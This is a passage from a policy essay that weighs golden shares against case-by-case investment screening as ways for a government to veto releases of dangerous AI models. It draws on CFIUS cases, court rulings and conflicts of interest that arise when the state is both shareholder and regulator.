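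Some safeguards against abuse make it more likely that the government will fail to act when it should. If a minister's silence counts as consent after 30 days, the government cannot hold up a release indefinitely, but an understaffed department may let a dangerous model through. If silence counts as refusal, the company risks having its release delayed because the department is understaffed. For the most dangerous models, the best compromise is probably to require the minister to approve or refuse the release, with reasons, by a short deadline, and to let a court order a decision if the minister misses it.

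Expiry dates have a similar drawback. They stop a government from keeping a veto simply because nobody has reviewed it, but the technology may be more dangerous by the time the veto ends. Having the legislature vote on whether to renew the veto would address both concerns better than automatic expiry.

### Does case-by-case review force a government to justify itself?

Supporters of screening can argue that it is harder to abuse than a golden share because officials must justify each use by identifying a particular transaction, a risk that comes from it and a remedy that fits. A court can then compare the remedy with the risk, as the Lazio court did when it annulled the time limits on UniCredit's conditions. A government with a golden share can influence a company without making any formal decision, so there may be nothing for a court to examine.

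In practice, much of screening is informal too. Only three of Capkun and Grazioli's 23 cases ended in a presidential order. In the other 20, the companies withdrew, and CFIUS got the result it wanted without any president having to defend it publicly.

The grounds are also flexible. Capkun and Grazioli point out that each administration interprets national security for itself and changes its view with events. Natural gas supplies, for instance, became a major concern only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some flexibility is necessary, since nobody could have written a good list of AI risks in 2007. But it also makes a false justification hard to disprove, and judges rarely try. In the LetterOne and *Ralls* cases, they left the government to assess the threat.

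Conditions can be even harder to check. Capkun and Grazioli had to leave out deals that CFIUS cleared with conditions, because the terms were not public. Even for failed deals, they searched news and company filings and found only 37 of the 68 that CFIUS counted between 2015 and 2019. The chipmaker Marvell told investors in 2019 that its security conditions might "materially and adversely affect" its results, but most readers could not judge whether those conditions were reasonable.

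One advantage of a golden share is that its vetoes are normally written in the company's articles or charter, where investors, journalists and legislators can read them. The public can see which powers Lutnick could threaten to use against U.S. Steel over Granite City, even though only the government and the company know exactly what he threatened. Ideally, the public would have both a list of the government's powers and a record of each use, but neither approach guarantees both.

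Case-by-case review is harder to abuse when it ends in a reasoned order that a court can examine than when it ends in a private bargain. With a private bargain, the main protection is that the government has to wait for another transaction to review before it can ask for more.

### Can a state be both shareholder and regulator?

Besides making a government reluctant to restrict its own company, a financial stake might lead it to impose stricter tests on a competitor. Investors who expect such favours may value the company more highly. This is one possible explanation for Bortolotti and Faccio's finding. If it is correct, the finding is much less reassuring, because a company's share price can be high even when state control harms competitors or the public.

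A golden share without economic rights removes this financial motive, because it pays no dividend and doesn't rise in value with Tarnbrook. The government still has other conflicts of interest, because it collects tax from the company, may depend on its products and may want a national champion. The veto also creates a new conflict, because a minister who approves a model shares the blame if it causes harm. A regulator in the same department might then hesitate to investigate the release, or accept the company's account too readily. Tarnbrook could also defend itself in court by arguing that the state had consented.

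The two roles also let officials use their power in one to get what they want in the other, even if the dividend is removed. For example, they could offer to consent to a training run if the company dropped a complaint about a government contract.

Oxera suggested that, for utilities, regulation by an independent authority would be less restrictive and more transparent than special rights. It accepted that a state may need a say over particular company decisions, but thought this gave little reason to block takeovers. Applying this approach to AI would mean leaving safety rules and investigations to an authority outside the minister's control. The minister could hold the golden share, but would have to publish the authority's advice before approving or refusing a release.
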